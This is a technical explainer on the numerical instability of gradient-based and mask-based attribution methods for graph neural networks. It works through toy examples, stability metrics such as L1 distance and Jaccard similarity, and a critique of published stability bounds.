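# Numerical instability of gradient and edge-mask explanations for graph neural networks

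## Graph neural networks, attribution scores and the meaning of instability

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In a molecule the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, while in a citation network the nodes are papers and the edges are references. Each node starts with a list of numbers called features, and the GNN combines features and edges to predict something, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or what subject a paper belongs to. Like other neural networks, GNNs are hard to interpret, so researchers have built many methods, called explainers, to explain their predictions. An explainer takes a trained GNN and one of its predictions and gives each edge, node or feature an attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to that prediction.

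These scores are often less stable than the predictions they explain. The highlighted edges can change while the prediction stays the same when someone reruns the explainer with a different random seed, deletes an edge that shouldn't matter, or moves the calculation to another processor. Sometimes this means the explanation was worthless, but a change in scores can also be correct or harmless. To tell which, one has to know what the scores measure, and this differs considerably between explainers.

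### Message passing at one node

Most GNNs work by message passing, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, set out as a common framework for several earlier models. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break each layer of the network into three steps:

$$m_{uv} = \text{MSG}(h_u, h_v), \qquad M_v = \text{AGG}(\{m_{uv}\}), \qquad h_v' = \text{UPDATE}(M_v, h_v)$$

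Here $h_v$ is node $v$'s current representation. Each neighbour $u$ sends $v$ a message, and $v$ pools the messages (for example, by adding or averaging them) and then updates its representation.

Suppose a node $v$ has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$. Messages are normally long vectors, but in this example each is a single number. Node $a$ sends 2 and $b$ sends 1, which $v$ adds to get 3. Suppose also that the network has only this one layer and uses the sum as its logit (its raw output before conversion to a probability) for the class "positive". The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a logit of 3 into a probability of 0.953, so the network predicts "positive".

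With a second layer, $v$ would also receive information from its neighbours' neighbours, and with $L$ layers, from every node up to $L$ steps away. These nodes and the edges that carry their messages to $v$ form the computation graph of $v$, and nothing outside it can affect the prediction for $v$. To make a prediction for a whole graph, the network pools the final representations of all the nodes.

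We attach to each of the two edges a weight $\omega$ that multiplies its message. The logit is then $2\omega_a + \omega_b$, and both weights are 1 in the original graph. We can now score the edges in at least three reasonable ways.

One score is the edge gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to an edge's weight. It is 2 for edge $a$ and 1 for edge $b$. Another score, called occlusion, is the drop in the logit when an edge is deleted. Deleting $a$ lowers the logit from 3 to 1, and deleting $b$ lowers it from 3 to 2, so the scores are again 2 and 1.

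The remaining option is to learn an edge mask: a set of weights between 0 and 1 that keeps the prediction while charging a price for every bit of edge it keeps. With a price of $\alpha$ per unit of weight, the mask minimises

$$-\ln \sigma(2\omega_a + \omega_b) + \alpha(\omega_a + \omega_b).$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the best mask is $\omega_a = 1$ and $\omega_b \approx 0.20$. At $\alpha = 0.04$ both weights are 1, and at $\alpha = 0.12$ $\omega_b$ drops to 0. The mask value of edge $b$ therefore covers its whole range even though the model, the graph and the prediction don't change. It measures how much of the edge is worth keeping under a given penalty $\alpha$, which is different from how much the edge contributed.

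This toy network is linear, a case in which the methods agree unusually well. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a single linear layer the usual gradient scores coincide with occlusion, and that the mask objective without its penalties keeps every edge whose gradient is positive. The network is no longer linear if its output stops rising once the total reaches 1, which makes the logit $\min(1,\, 2\omega_a + \omega_b)$.

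| Method | Sum: edge $a$ | Sum: edge $b$ | Capped sum: edge $a$ | Capped sum: edge $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleting the edge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Learned mask, price 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |

The capped function is saturated, or flat, where the model operates, so its derivative is zero. Deleting either edge alone doesn't change the logit, because the other edge still reaches the cap. Deleting both lowers the logit from 1 to 0, so the edges do matter. Integrated gradients, defined below, split that drop between the two edges. The mask keeps half of edge $a$, because that is the smallest mask that reaches the cap. The four methods therefore give three different answers without any instability.

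### Explainers that use gradients

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, sort the common explainers into those that draw on the model's internal gradients and those that mask parts of the input and watch the output. The simplest gradient method is saliency:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is a feature or an edge weight. Many implementations take the absolute value. Applied to edges, saliency is the edge gradient above. A detail that causes trouble is the choice of $f$. In the uncapped example the derivative of the logit with respect to edge $a$ is 2, but the derivative of the probability is $2\,\sigma(3)(1-\sigma(3)) \approx 0.09$. As the model grows more confident, that second number shrinks towards zero while the first stays at 2.

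Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

$$s_i = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

For an edge in an unweighted graph, the input is 1, so the score equals the edge gradient. The method gives a different score only for node features or for edges with weights other than 1.

Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with flat regions by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

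$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A natural baseline for edges is a graph with all edge weights at zero. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In the capped example, 0.67 and 0.33 add up to 1. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The straight path is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy completeness too. If a path in the capped example switches on the edges one at a time, whichever of $a$ and $b$ comes first gets the whole score of 1.

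### Explainers that learn a mask

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, starts from a search problem. It looks for the small subgraph that carries the most information about the prediction, but a graph with $|E|$ edges has $2^{|E|}$ subsets of edges, far too many to try. So GNNExplainer lets each edge be partly present, with a weight $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the numbers $M_{ij}$ by gradient descent. In the form that He and colleagues give for common implementations, the objective is

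$$\min_{\Omega}\; \text{CE}\big(Y_v, \Phi(v; G_\Omega)\big) + \alpha \lVert\Omega\rVert_1 + \beta H(\Omega)$$

$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\big[\omega_{ij}\ln\omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\ln(1-\omega_{ij})\big]$$

The cross-entropy prediction loss, CE, is small when the model still predicts the original class $Y_v$ from the masked graph. The size term $\alpha\lVert\Omega\rVert_1$ is the penalty per unit of edge from the toy example. The entropy term $\beta H(\Omega)$ is largest when mask values are one half and zero when they are all 0 or 1, so it pushes each edge to be either in or out.

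The derivation of this kind of objective assumes convexity, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption. Gradient descent therefore settles in a local minimum, which may depend on the starting values and hence on the random seed, and different masks can reach the same objective value. Each descent step follows edge gradients computed on the partly masked graph, so problems with those gradients can also affect the mask.

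PGExplainer, introduced by Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, doesn't optimise a fresh mask for each prediction. It trains one small neural network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that scores any edge from the final representations of its two ends and of the node to be explained. During training it turns each score $q_{ij}$ into a random, nearly binary edge weight:

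$$q_{ij} = \text{MLP}([z_i; z_j; z_v]), \qquad \hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\epsilon - \ln(1-\epsilon) + q_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a random draw between 0 and 1, and a low temperature $\tau$ pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy between the original predictions and the predictions on the sampled graphs, over many examples at once. Afterwards, the edges with the highest scores form the explanation. The random draws affect these scores through training.

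GraphMASK, from Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, also trains a shared network, but it makes a separate decision for each edge in each layer $k$. A gate $g$ near 0 swaps the message for a learned stand-in $\bar m^{(k)}$:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = g_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - g_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\,\bar m^{(k)}$$

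The stand-in is there because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours can misbehave when messages simply vanish. Training looks for the fewest open gates that keep the output within a tolerance $\kappa$ of the original:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi,\,\bar m}\;\sum_{G}\Big[\sum_{k,(u,v)} \mathbf{1}[g_{uv}^{(k)} \ne 0] + \lambda\big(D[f(G)\,\Vert\, f(G_S)] - \kappa\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ stands for the gate network's parameters, $G_S$ for the graph with some messages swapped out, and $D$ for a measure of how far apart the two outputs are.

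The gate network is shared to reduce what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias. For example, a model might check whether a node has more black edges than blue ones. A mask fitted to a single prediction can remove every edge except one black one, since one black edge and no blue edges still gives "more black". This mask preserves the prediction but misrepresents the model, which counted all the edges. Such masks are less likely when the gate depends only on information available to the layer and has to work across a whole dataset.

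In ordinary edge masking one number does two jobs. As Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, point out, the mask value multiplies the message and also serves as the attribution score. Multiplying a message by 0.5 weakens the information it carries, but it also cuts the message's squared length to a quarter. *NICE* tracks that side effect with the message scale, the mean squared length of the messages in layer $l$:

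$$\mathcal{S}^{(l)}(G) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v)\in E}\big\lVert m_{uv}^{(l)}\big\rVert^2$$

### From scores to a list of edges

People rarely look at the raw scores and instead see a picture, such as a molecule with ten bonds in red. The usual method is to sort the edges by score and keep the first $k$, called the top-$k$ explanation, where $k$ may be a fixed number or a share of the edges. Implementations differ in how they handle ties. Ying and colleagues lower a threshold until the explanation is big enough and keep every edge tied at the threshold. PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, keeps exactly $k$ edges and so has to break ties, as Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) observe in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*.

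Sorting edges by score and keeping the top $k$ discards the distances between scores. Suppose five edges score 0.91, 0.62, 0.6101, 0.6100 and 0.12, and $k$ is 3. Raising the fourth score by 0.0002 puts that edge ahead of the third, so one of the three selected edges changes even though the scores are almost the same. The stability of the list depends on the gap between the lowest included score and the highest excluded one. If every score moves by less than half that gap, no excluded edge can overtake an included one, so the same edges are selected. If the gap is close to zero, almost any disturbance can change the list. If it is exactly zero, the scores don't determine a unique list of $k$ edges.

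### Defining and measuring instability

Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, define stability for a node whose features someone changes very slightly, or whose edges someone rewires with a small probability, without affecting the prediction. The explanation is stable if the distance between the old and new explanations is at most some small $\delta$. The same definition extends naturally to other disturbances. Write $c$ for everything that goes into an explanation (the graph, the model's weights, the random seed, the arithmetic) and $c'$ for the same with one small change. Then

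$$\text{instability} = D\big(E(c), E(c')\big), \quad \text{provided that } \hat y(c) = \hat y(c')$$

where $E$ is the explanation, $\hat y$ the predicted class and $D$ a distance.

The condition on $\hat y$ is weak. A logit can fall from 3 to 0.1 without changing the predicted class, and the explanation shouldn't be expected to stay the same after such a large change. In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) therefore also require the logits, or the internal representations, of the original and disturbed graphs to be within a small distance of each other. They then take the worst case over all the disturbed graphs that meet both conditions.

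Two choices of $D$ matter most. The normalised L1 distance averages the absolute differences between two masks:

$$D_1(s, s') = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}|s_e - s'_e|$$

*Probing GNN Explainers* applies a normalised L1 distance to binary masks that mark the top 25% of edges or features with a 1. For such masks, the distance is the share of entries on which the two explanations disagree. Its scale is easy to misread. Two masks with no marked entries in common score only 0.5, and a score of 0.375, which looks like moderate agreement, is about what two masks picked independently at random would get ($2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.375$).

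Jaccard similarity compares two sets of edges $A$ and $B$ and runs the other way, with 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If $r$ of the $k$ edges are replaced, the Jaccard similarity is $J = (k-r)/(k+r)$. For ten edges, one replacement gives 0.82, three give 0.54 and five give 0.33. A similarity of 0.5 means that only a third of the edges changed. The L1 distance between the raw scores can also be tiny when the top-$k$ list changes substantially. In the five-edge example, the L1 distance is 0.00004, while the Jaccard similarity between the top-3 lists is 0.5.

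The meaning of instability also depends on what is varied. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023) compares explanations after adding or deleting a few edges, after changing the explainer's seed, and after changing the GNN's architecture. Changing the architecture replaces the model, so the two explanations describe different functions, and disagreement between them is poor evidence against the explainer. Nerini and colleagues reserve "stability" for agreement between repeated runs on the same input and model. This definition doesn't cover small changes to the graph, and a saliency map computed in a fixed order meets it automatically.

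Some papers use "stability" for quantities that can't be compared with a Jaccard similarity between runs. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures how much an explanation's accuracy changes when noise nodes are added to the graph. This change can be zero even if one set of wrong edges replaces another. In *Zorro* (2021), stability concerns whether an explanation remains valid when the inputs it left out take different values. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) uses the word for how little fidelity, a measure of how well the explanation accounts for the output, varies between larger and smaller explanations.

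### Four reasons why scores change

The distance between two explanations doesn't show why they differ. At least four causes can produce the same drop in Jaccard similarity, and they should be judged differently.

The model's computation may really have changed. In the uncapped example, the neighbours' features could change so that $a$ sends 0.5 and $b$ sends 2.5. The logit would still be exactly 3, but edge $b$ would now contribute most of it, and an explainer that still selected edge $a$ would be wrong. The extra check on logits would miss this change, and so would a check on $v$'s final representation, because $v$ holds only the total. Detecting it requires comparing the individual messages, or deleting the edges again to see whether the effects have changed.

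An explanation can also change a lot because the explainer amplifies a tiny change in the model. Many GNNs use the ReLU function, $\max(0, x)$, which is flat below zero and has slope 1 above it. Suppose part of the network computes $\max(0,\, 2\omega_a + \omega_b - t)$, both edge weights are 1, and a small disturbance moves the threshold $t$ from 3.001 to 2.999. The output rises only from 0 to 0.001, but its gradient with respect to edge $a$'s weight jumps from 0 to 2. Both gradients are correct, but they are a poor guide to what the edge contributed, since deleting it would have lowered the output by 0 before the disturbance and 0.001 after. Bounds on how fast gradients can change help with smooth networks, but no such bound holds at the ReLU's corner. The top-$k$ cut, which is the last step in nearly every method, can amplify small differences in the same way.

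Several explanations may also be equally good. If both neighbours in the capped example send a message of 1, the masks $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ each keep the full logit with a single edge, so two runs can return different masks that are both correct. Xu and colleagues describe a real molecule of this kind, 1,4-dinitrobenzene, in which swapping the two nitro groups leaves the graph unchanged. In exact arithmetic, a gradient explainer must give both groups equal scores, but a list of exactly $k$ edges may have room for only one. Which one is listed then depends on the order of edges in an array or on the hardware. Explanations can also be equally valid without such symmetry. In a dataset of mutagenic molecules, Agarwal and colleagues count carbon rings with either of two chemical groups as valid explanations, and they score an explainer against the valid explanation closest to its output.

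A direct test for such ties is to feed both explanations to the model and compare the outputs. Rerunning the explainer can miss them. As Xu and colleagues argue, code that always breaks ties by array position returns the same edges every time and gets a perfect stability score, even though its choice is arbitrary.

Finally, the arithmetic may have lost precision. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, because the numbers the format can store at that size are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect. Subtracting first gives 1. A GNN adds up messages at every node in every layer, and the explainer adds up gradients on the way back, so reordering the list of edges can change the last digits of a score. Repeating the calculation in 64-bit arithmetic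 is an easy check. If the discrepancy shrinks by many orders of magnitude, rounding was the cause.

These causes also combine. Rounding makes two scores that should be equal differ by one part in ten million, this difference decides their order because the scores are otherwise tied, and the top-$k$ cut then selects a different edge. It is accurate to call this a numerical error, but 64-bit arithmetic would only make the selection more consistent, because the two edges would still be equally good.

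## Mathematical analysis of gradient scores

ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $z = 0$. In a GNN that uses ReLU, a tiny change in the input can therefore make the gradients jump, even though the output is continuous and can change only slightly.

### One ReLU at its corner

Suppose nodes $a$ and $b$ send the numbers $x_a$ and $x_b$ to a node whose network computes

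$$f = 10\cdot\text{ReLU}(\omega_a x_a - \omega_b x_b).$$

Both edge weights are 1 and $x_b = 0.99$. If $x_a = 1.00$, the ReLU receives 0.01 and $f = 0.1$. If $x_a$ drops to 0.98, the ReLU receives $-0.01$ and $f = 0$. When the rest of the network adds 3 to the logit, the logit goes from 3.1 to 3.0 and the probability from 0.957 to 0.953, which for most purposes is the same prediction. The edge gradients are

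$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_a} = 10\,x_a, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega_b} = -10\,x_b$$

while the ReLU's input is positive, and both are 0 while it is negative. So the score of edge $a$ falls from 10 to 0, and the score of edge $b$ goes from $-9.9$ to 0.

Even a smaller disturbance can make the gradient jump. Moving $x_a$ from 0.9901 to 0.9899 changes $f$ by only 0.001, but the gradient for edge $a$ still drops from 9.901 to 0. A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant $K$ such that its output always changes by at most $K$ times the change in its input, and the smallest such $K$ is its Lipschitz constant. No such constant exists for the gradient here. ReLU is Lipschitz continuous with constant 1, but its derivative is not Lipschitz continuous.

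The effects of deleting each edge, by contrast, barely change. Without edge $a$, $f$ would be 0 both before and after the change, so the edge contributed 0.1 before and 0 after. Without edge $b$, $f$ would be 10 before and 9.8 after, so the edge lowered the output by 9.9 before and 9.8 after. A deletion score is the difference between two outputs, so it can't change quickly if neither output can.

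### Replacing the corner with a curve

Softplus, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is a smooth approximation to ReLU, and its derivative is the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$. If softplus replaces ReLU in the example, the gradient for edge $a$ changes only from 5.025 to 4.876.

But this is the gradient of a different model. The softplus network outputs 6.98 and 6.88 where the ReLU network outputs 0.1 and 0. One can make the two agree better with a sharper curve, $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(1+e^{\beta z})$, which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. The jump then comes back:

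| Activation | Output before | Output after | Gradient of edge $a$ before | Gradient of edge $a$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 6.982 | 6.882 | 5.025 | 4.876 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.744 | 0.644 | 5.250 | 4.655 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 0.131 | 0.031 | 7.311 | 2.636 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1000$ | 0.100 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 0.000 |
| ReLU | 0.100 | 0.000 | 10.000 | 0.000 |

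*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) attributes this to the second derivative of the softplus, which can be as large as $\beta/4$. A bound on how fast the gradient changes therefore grows with $\beta$ and diverges in the ReLU limit. The largest gap between softplus and ReLU is $\ln 2/\beta$, so halving it doubles the rate at which the gradient may change.

*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) proposes deliberately replacing ReLU with softplus in a copy of the network and calculating explanations on that copy. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses similar smoothing in its theory. Its guarantees assume a smooth gradient, which fails at ReLU's corners, so the paper extends them to ReLU networks by averaging the model over Gaussian noise. The extended guarantees apply to the averaged model.

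### A bound on the change in gradient

In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal and colleagues derive a stability guarantee for plain gradient scores. Their Theorem 2 states that

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_{u'}} f - \nabla_{x_u} f\rVert \le \gamma_3\,\lVert x_{u'} - x_u\rVert,$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of the node whose prediction needs explaining, $x_{u'}$ is a slightly disturbed version, and $\gamma_3$ is a product of weight norms. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The scores here belong to the node's own features, so the theorem isn't directly about edge gradients. Also, the function $f$ that the proof differentiates is the cross-entropy loss, whereas the examples above differentiate the logit.

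The proof takes a GNN with one message-passing layer and a linear classifier:

$$z_u = W_a x_u + W_n\sum_{v\in\mathcal N_u} x_v, \qquad h_u = \text{softplus}(z_u), \qquad \hat y_u = \text{softmax}(W_{fc}h_u + b)$$

$W_a$ acts on the node's own features, and $W_n$ acts on the features of its neighbours $\mathcal N_u$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The argument has four steps.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of one factor per stage. The loss contributes $\hat y_u - y$, the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label, and softplus contributes its slope $\sigma(z_u)$:
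$$g = W_a^\top\,\text{diag}(\sigma(z_u))\,W_{fc}^\top(\hat y_u - y)$$
2. Agarwal and colleagues treat $\hat y_u$ as identical for the original and the disturbed node. Only the slopes then differ:
$$g' - g = W_a^\top\,\text{diag}(\sigma(z_{u'}) - \sigma(z_u))\,W_{fc}^\top(\hat y_u - y)$$
3. They drop the neighbour term, so that $z_u$ changes by $W_a(x_{u'} - x_u)$. The sigmoid changes no faster than its input, so the slopes change by at most $\lVert W_a\rVert\,\lVert x_{u'} - x_u\rVert$.
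4. Multiplying the norms gives
$$\gamma_3 = \lVert y - \hat y_u\rVert\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\lVert W_a\rVert^2$$

$W_a$ appears twice because the features pass through it on the way in and the gradient passes back through it on the way out.

To apply the bound to the example, we treat $x_a$ as the disturbed feature and differentiate $f$ itself, which removes the factor $\lVert y - \hat y_u\rVert$. The norms are 10 and 1 and the input moves by 0.02, so the gradient should change by at most $10 \times 1^2 \times 0.02 = 0.2$. With softplus, the derivative with respect to $x_a$ goes from 5.025 to 4.975. This change of 0.05 is a quarter of the bound, because the sigmoid's steepest slope is 1/4 and the proof assumes only that it is at most 1. With ReLU, the derivative goes from 10 to 0, a change of 10, or fifty times the bound.

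### Gaps in the proof

Theorem 2 assumes only that the activation function is Lipschitz, which is true of ReLU. But the proof requires the activation function's *derivative* to be Lipschitz, and the ReLU example is a counterexample to the theorem as worded.

The assumption of fixed probabilities is a problem even for softplus, because the proof counts a prediction as unaffected only if its probabilities stay exactly the same, and few real disturbances meet that condition. For example, a two-class softplus network could have $W_a = 1$, a single feature $x_u = 5$, and a correct class that leads the other by $10\cdot\text{softplus}(x_u)$ plus a bias that brings the lead to 3. Raising $x_u$ to 5.01 moves the probability from 0.953 to 0.957. The size of the loss gradient falls from 0.471 to 0.428, a change of 0.043, but the formula allows only 0.0047. Nearly all of this change comes from the factor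 $\hat y_u - y$, which the proof treats as constant.

This gap can be closed by keeping the missing term. Softmax has Lipschitz constant 1/2, a fact that Gany, Landrier and colleagues (2026), in *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs*, use for a different purpose. With it, and with the sigmoid's true constant of 1/4, the same argument in Euclidean norms gives

$$\lVert g' - g\rVert \le \lVert W_a\rVert^2\Big(\tfrac14\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\lVert\hat y_u - y\rVert + \tfrac12\lVert W_{fc}\rVert^2\Big)\lVert x_{u'} - x_u\rVert.$$

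So a theorem of this kind holds for one smooth layer, with a constant that no longer goes to zero as the model becomes confident and correct. Differentiating the logit avoids both this problem and probability gradients so small that they round to zero.

Dropping the neighbour term is harmless if only the node's features change, because the term is the same before and after and cancels. If someone rewires an edge, it doesn't cancel. Agarwal and colleagues justify dropping it by the low probability of rewiring, but a rare event can still have a large effect. If $x_u$ stays the same and one neighbour replaces another, the right-hand side of the theorem is zero, while $z_u$, the slopes and the gradient can all change. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee against changes to the graph. A valid bound would need a further term that contains $\lVert W_n\rVert$ and the change in the sum of the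 neighbours' features.

Edge gradients need one more term because the derivative with respect to an edge's weight contains the message. In the softplus example, the gradient for edge $a$ fell by 0.149, and about 0.1 of that came from $x_a$ shrinking from 1.00 to 0.98. This part of the change is legitimate because the edge carried a smaller message.

### More than one layer

For $L$ message-passing layers, Agarwal and colleagues give

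$$\gamma_3 = \lVert y - \hat y_u\rVert\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{L}\lVert W_{a,l}\rVert\Big)\lVert W_{a,1}\rVert.$$

This doesn't follow from the one-layer proof. Ignore the neighbours for a moment and write $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the weights of two softplus layers and $w$ for the weights of the logit. The logit's gradient is $W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2\,w$, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the slopes in the two layers. A change in the input alters both sets of slopes, and each adds its own term:

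$$\lVert g' - g\rVert \le \tfrac14\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert W_1\rVert^2\,\lVert W_2\rVert\,\big(1 + \lVert W_2\rVert\big)\,\lVert x' - x\rVert$$

The 1 in the last bracket comes from the first layer's slopes and the $\lVert W_2\rVert$ from the second layer's. The published formula has no counterpart to the second term, and this omission can matter. Suppose $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = 10$ and $w = 1$, the input is 5, and a constant is added so that the argument of the second softplus is 0. The gradient then changes at a rate of about 25 per unit of input. The published product, again without the loss factor, gives a bound of 10, while the corrected bound is 27.5.

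Restoring the neighbours creates another difficulty, because in two layers a node's features also return to it through its neighbours. In a network with no activation functions, the total weight on $x_u$ after two layers is $W_{a,2}W_{a,1} + d_u W_{n,2}W_{n,1}$, where $d_u$ is the number of neighbours. A product of the $W_a$ norms alone omits the second term, which comes from these return paths.

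As expected, the bounds that Gany and colleagues derive contain a sum over layers and a factor for the largest number of neighbours. They limit how far a GNN's outputs, rather than its gradients, can move when edges change, but the accompanying test also applies well to gradient bounds. Gany and colleagues test whether a stability bound is tighter than a trivial one, which limits the distance between any two outputs the model could produce on any admissible graph. The trivial bound ignores how the edges changed, so a stability bound that fails this test gains nothing from using that information.

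For graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which add up neighbours' features and pass the total through a small neural network, whether the stability bound is tighter than the trivial one depends on the data. On the citation network Cora, where one node has 168 neighbours, the stability bound was at most 0.31 times the trivial bound with up to eight layers. On molecules from the MUTAG dataset, where no atom has more than three neighbours, it was useless at eight layers, at 1.27 to 2.44 times the trivial bound. For single-head graph attention networks, which weight each neighbour by a learned attention score, the stability bound was never tighter than the trivial one.

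Theorem 2 can also be compared with a trivial bound. The slopes of softplus and ReLU lie between 0 and 1, so with the probabilities held fixed, no disturbance can change the gradient by more than $\lVert W_a\rVert\,\lVert W_{fc}\rVert\,\lVert\hat y_u - y\rVert$. Theorem 2 gives a tighter bound only when $\lVert W_a\rVert\,\lVert x_{u'} - x_u\rVert$ is below 1. The trivial bound also holds for ReLU, unlike Theorem 2's. In the ReLU example, the trivial bound is 10, again without the loss factor, and the gradient changed by exactly 10.

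### Rescaling the weights

Agarwal and colleagues interpret their theorem as predicting that gradient explanations are less stable for GNNs whose layer weights have larger norms. An upper bound can't establish this by itself, since a larger bound on instability doesn't imply greater instability. Two ways of rescaling a network show how weakly the norms and the instability can be related.

Multiply every logit by a positive number $c$. All the logit gradients also grow by $c$, so the ranking of the edges and the top-$k$ explanation stay the same. The raw distance between two gradient explanations grows by $c$, as the bound would suggest, but the Jaccard similarity between their top-$k$ lists doesn't change. Raw distances between gradients are therefore hard to compare across models unless someone normalises the scores first. (Probability gradients behave less simply. With three or more classes,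 each edge's score mixes the gradients of all the logits in proportions that depend on $c$, and the ranking can change.)

The other rescaling does not change even the logits. For positive $c$, $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\cdot\text{ReLU}(z)$, so multiplying all the first layer's weights and biases by $c$ and dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ gives the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) used this to show that several measures of how flat a trained network's loss is can shrink considerably without any change in the network's behaviour, and *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) gives the version with biases. Gradients with respect to features and edge weights depend only on the function, so they do not change either. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls this property implementation invariance and requires it of attribution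 methods.

The constant $\gamma_3$ doesn't have this property. It contains $\lVert W_a\rVert^2\lVert W_{fc}\rVert$, which the rescaling multiplies by $c^2 \times \frac1c = c$. In the ReLU example, with an inner weight of 1 and an outer weight of 10, the product is 10. Rewriting the network with an inner weight of 100 and an outer weight of 0.1 makes it 1,000, and using 0.01 and 1,000 makes it 0.1. The gradient jumps from 10 to 0 in all three cases. So for a ReLU network the product depends on how training divided the scale between layers, and comparing it across two such networks doesn't show which has the less stable gradients.

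In softplus networks, by contrast, rescaling the weights changes the function. Dividing the outer weight by $c$ and multiplying the inner weight by $c$ gives $\frac1c\,\text{softplus}(cz)$, which is exactly the sharper softplus with $\beta = c$. Its gradient can change up to $c$ times as fast, so the bound should grow, though it is still a worst case. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a simpler bound on how fast a network's output can change, the product of layer norms, is often far too large, partly because it doesn't use the limits on activation slopes.

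Paths through the network are a better guide for ReLU networks. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) writes a ReLU network's output as a sum over all paths from the inputs (or a bias) to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights times its input if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. A factor of $c$ in one layer and $1/c$ in the next cancel within each product. The paper's theorem limits how far the output moves when the weights change, so it can't replace Theorem 2. But the path formula shows that a gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, then jumps by the total weight of the active paths through that unit. To predict instability, one would want to know how close the units are to switching and how much path weight each carries.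 In the example, a change of 0.01 in $x_a$ is enough to switch the unit, and the path weight from $x_a$ is 10. Rescaling the layers by $c$ and $1/c$ changes neither number.

The example is extreme because everything goes through one unit. In a layer with hundreds of units, a single switch may alter only a small part of each edge's gradient. Measurements and the benchmarks are needed to determine how often trained GNNs show large jumps.

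### Inactive units

After $x_a$ falls to 0.98, both edges get a gradient of zero. This is reasonable for edge $a$, since deleting it changes nothing. But edge $b$ keeps the unit off, and deleting it would raise the output from 0 to 9.8. An edge from a third node whose message is always zero would get the same score as edge $b$. A zero gradient can therefore mean that an edge is irrelevant, or that it suppresses a unit enough that small changes to its weight have no effect.

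He and colleagues note this difficulty in their analysis of edge gradients. When a neuron is inactive, its gradient doesn't show what effect an edge would have on an active path. To analyze ReLU networks anyway, they assume that each unit is active independently with the same probability $\rho$. The expected derivative across a layer is then $\rho$ times its weight matrix, so on average the network behaves like a linear one. This approximation may describe a large network as a whole fairly well, but it doesn't describe a single prediction near a corner, where the actual gradient is 10 or 0 and the average is 5.

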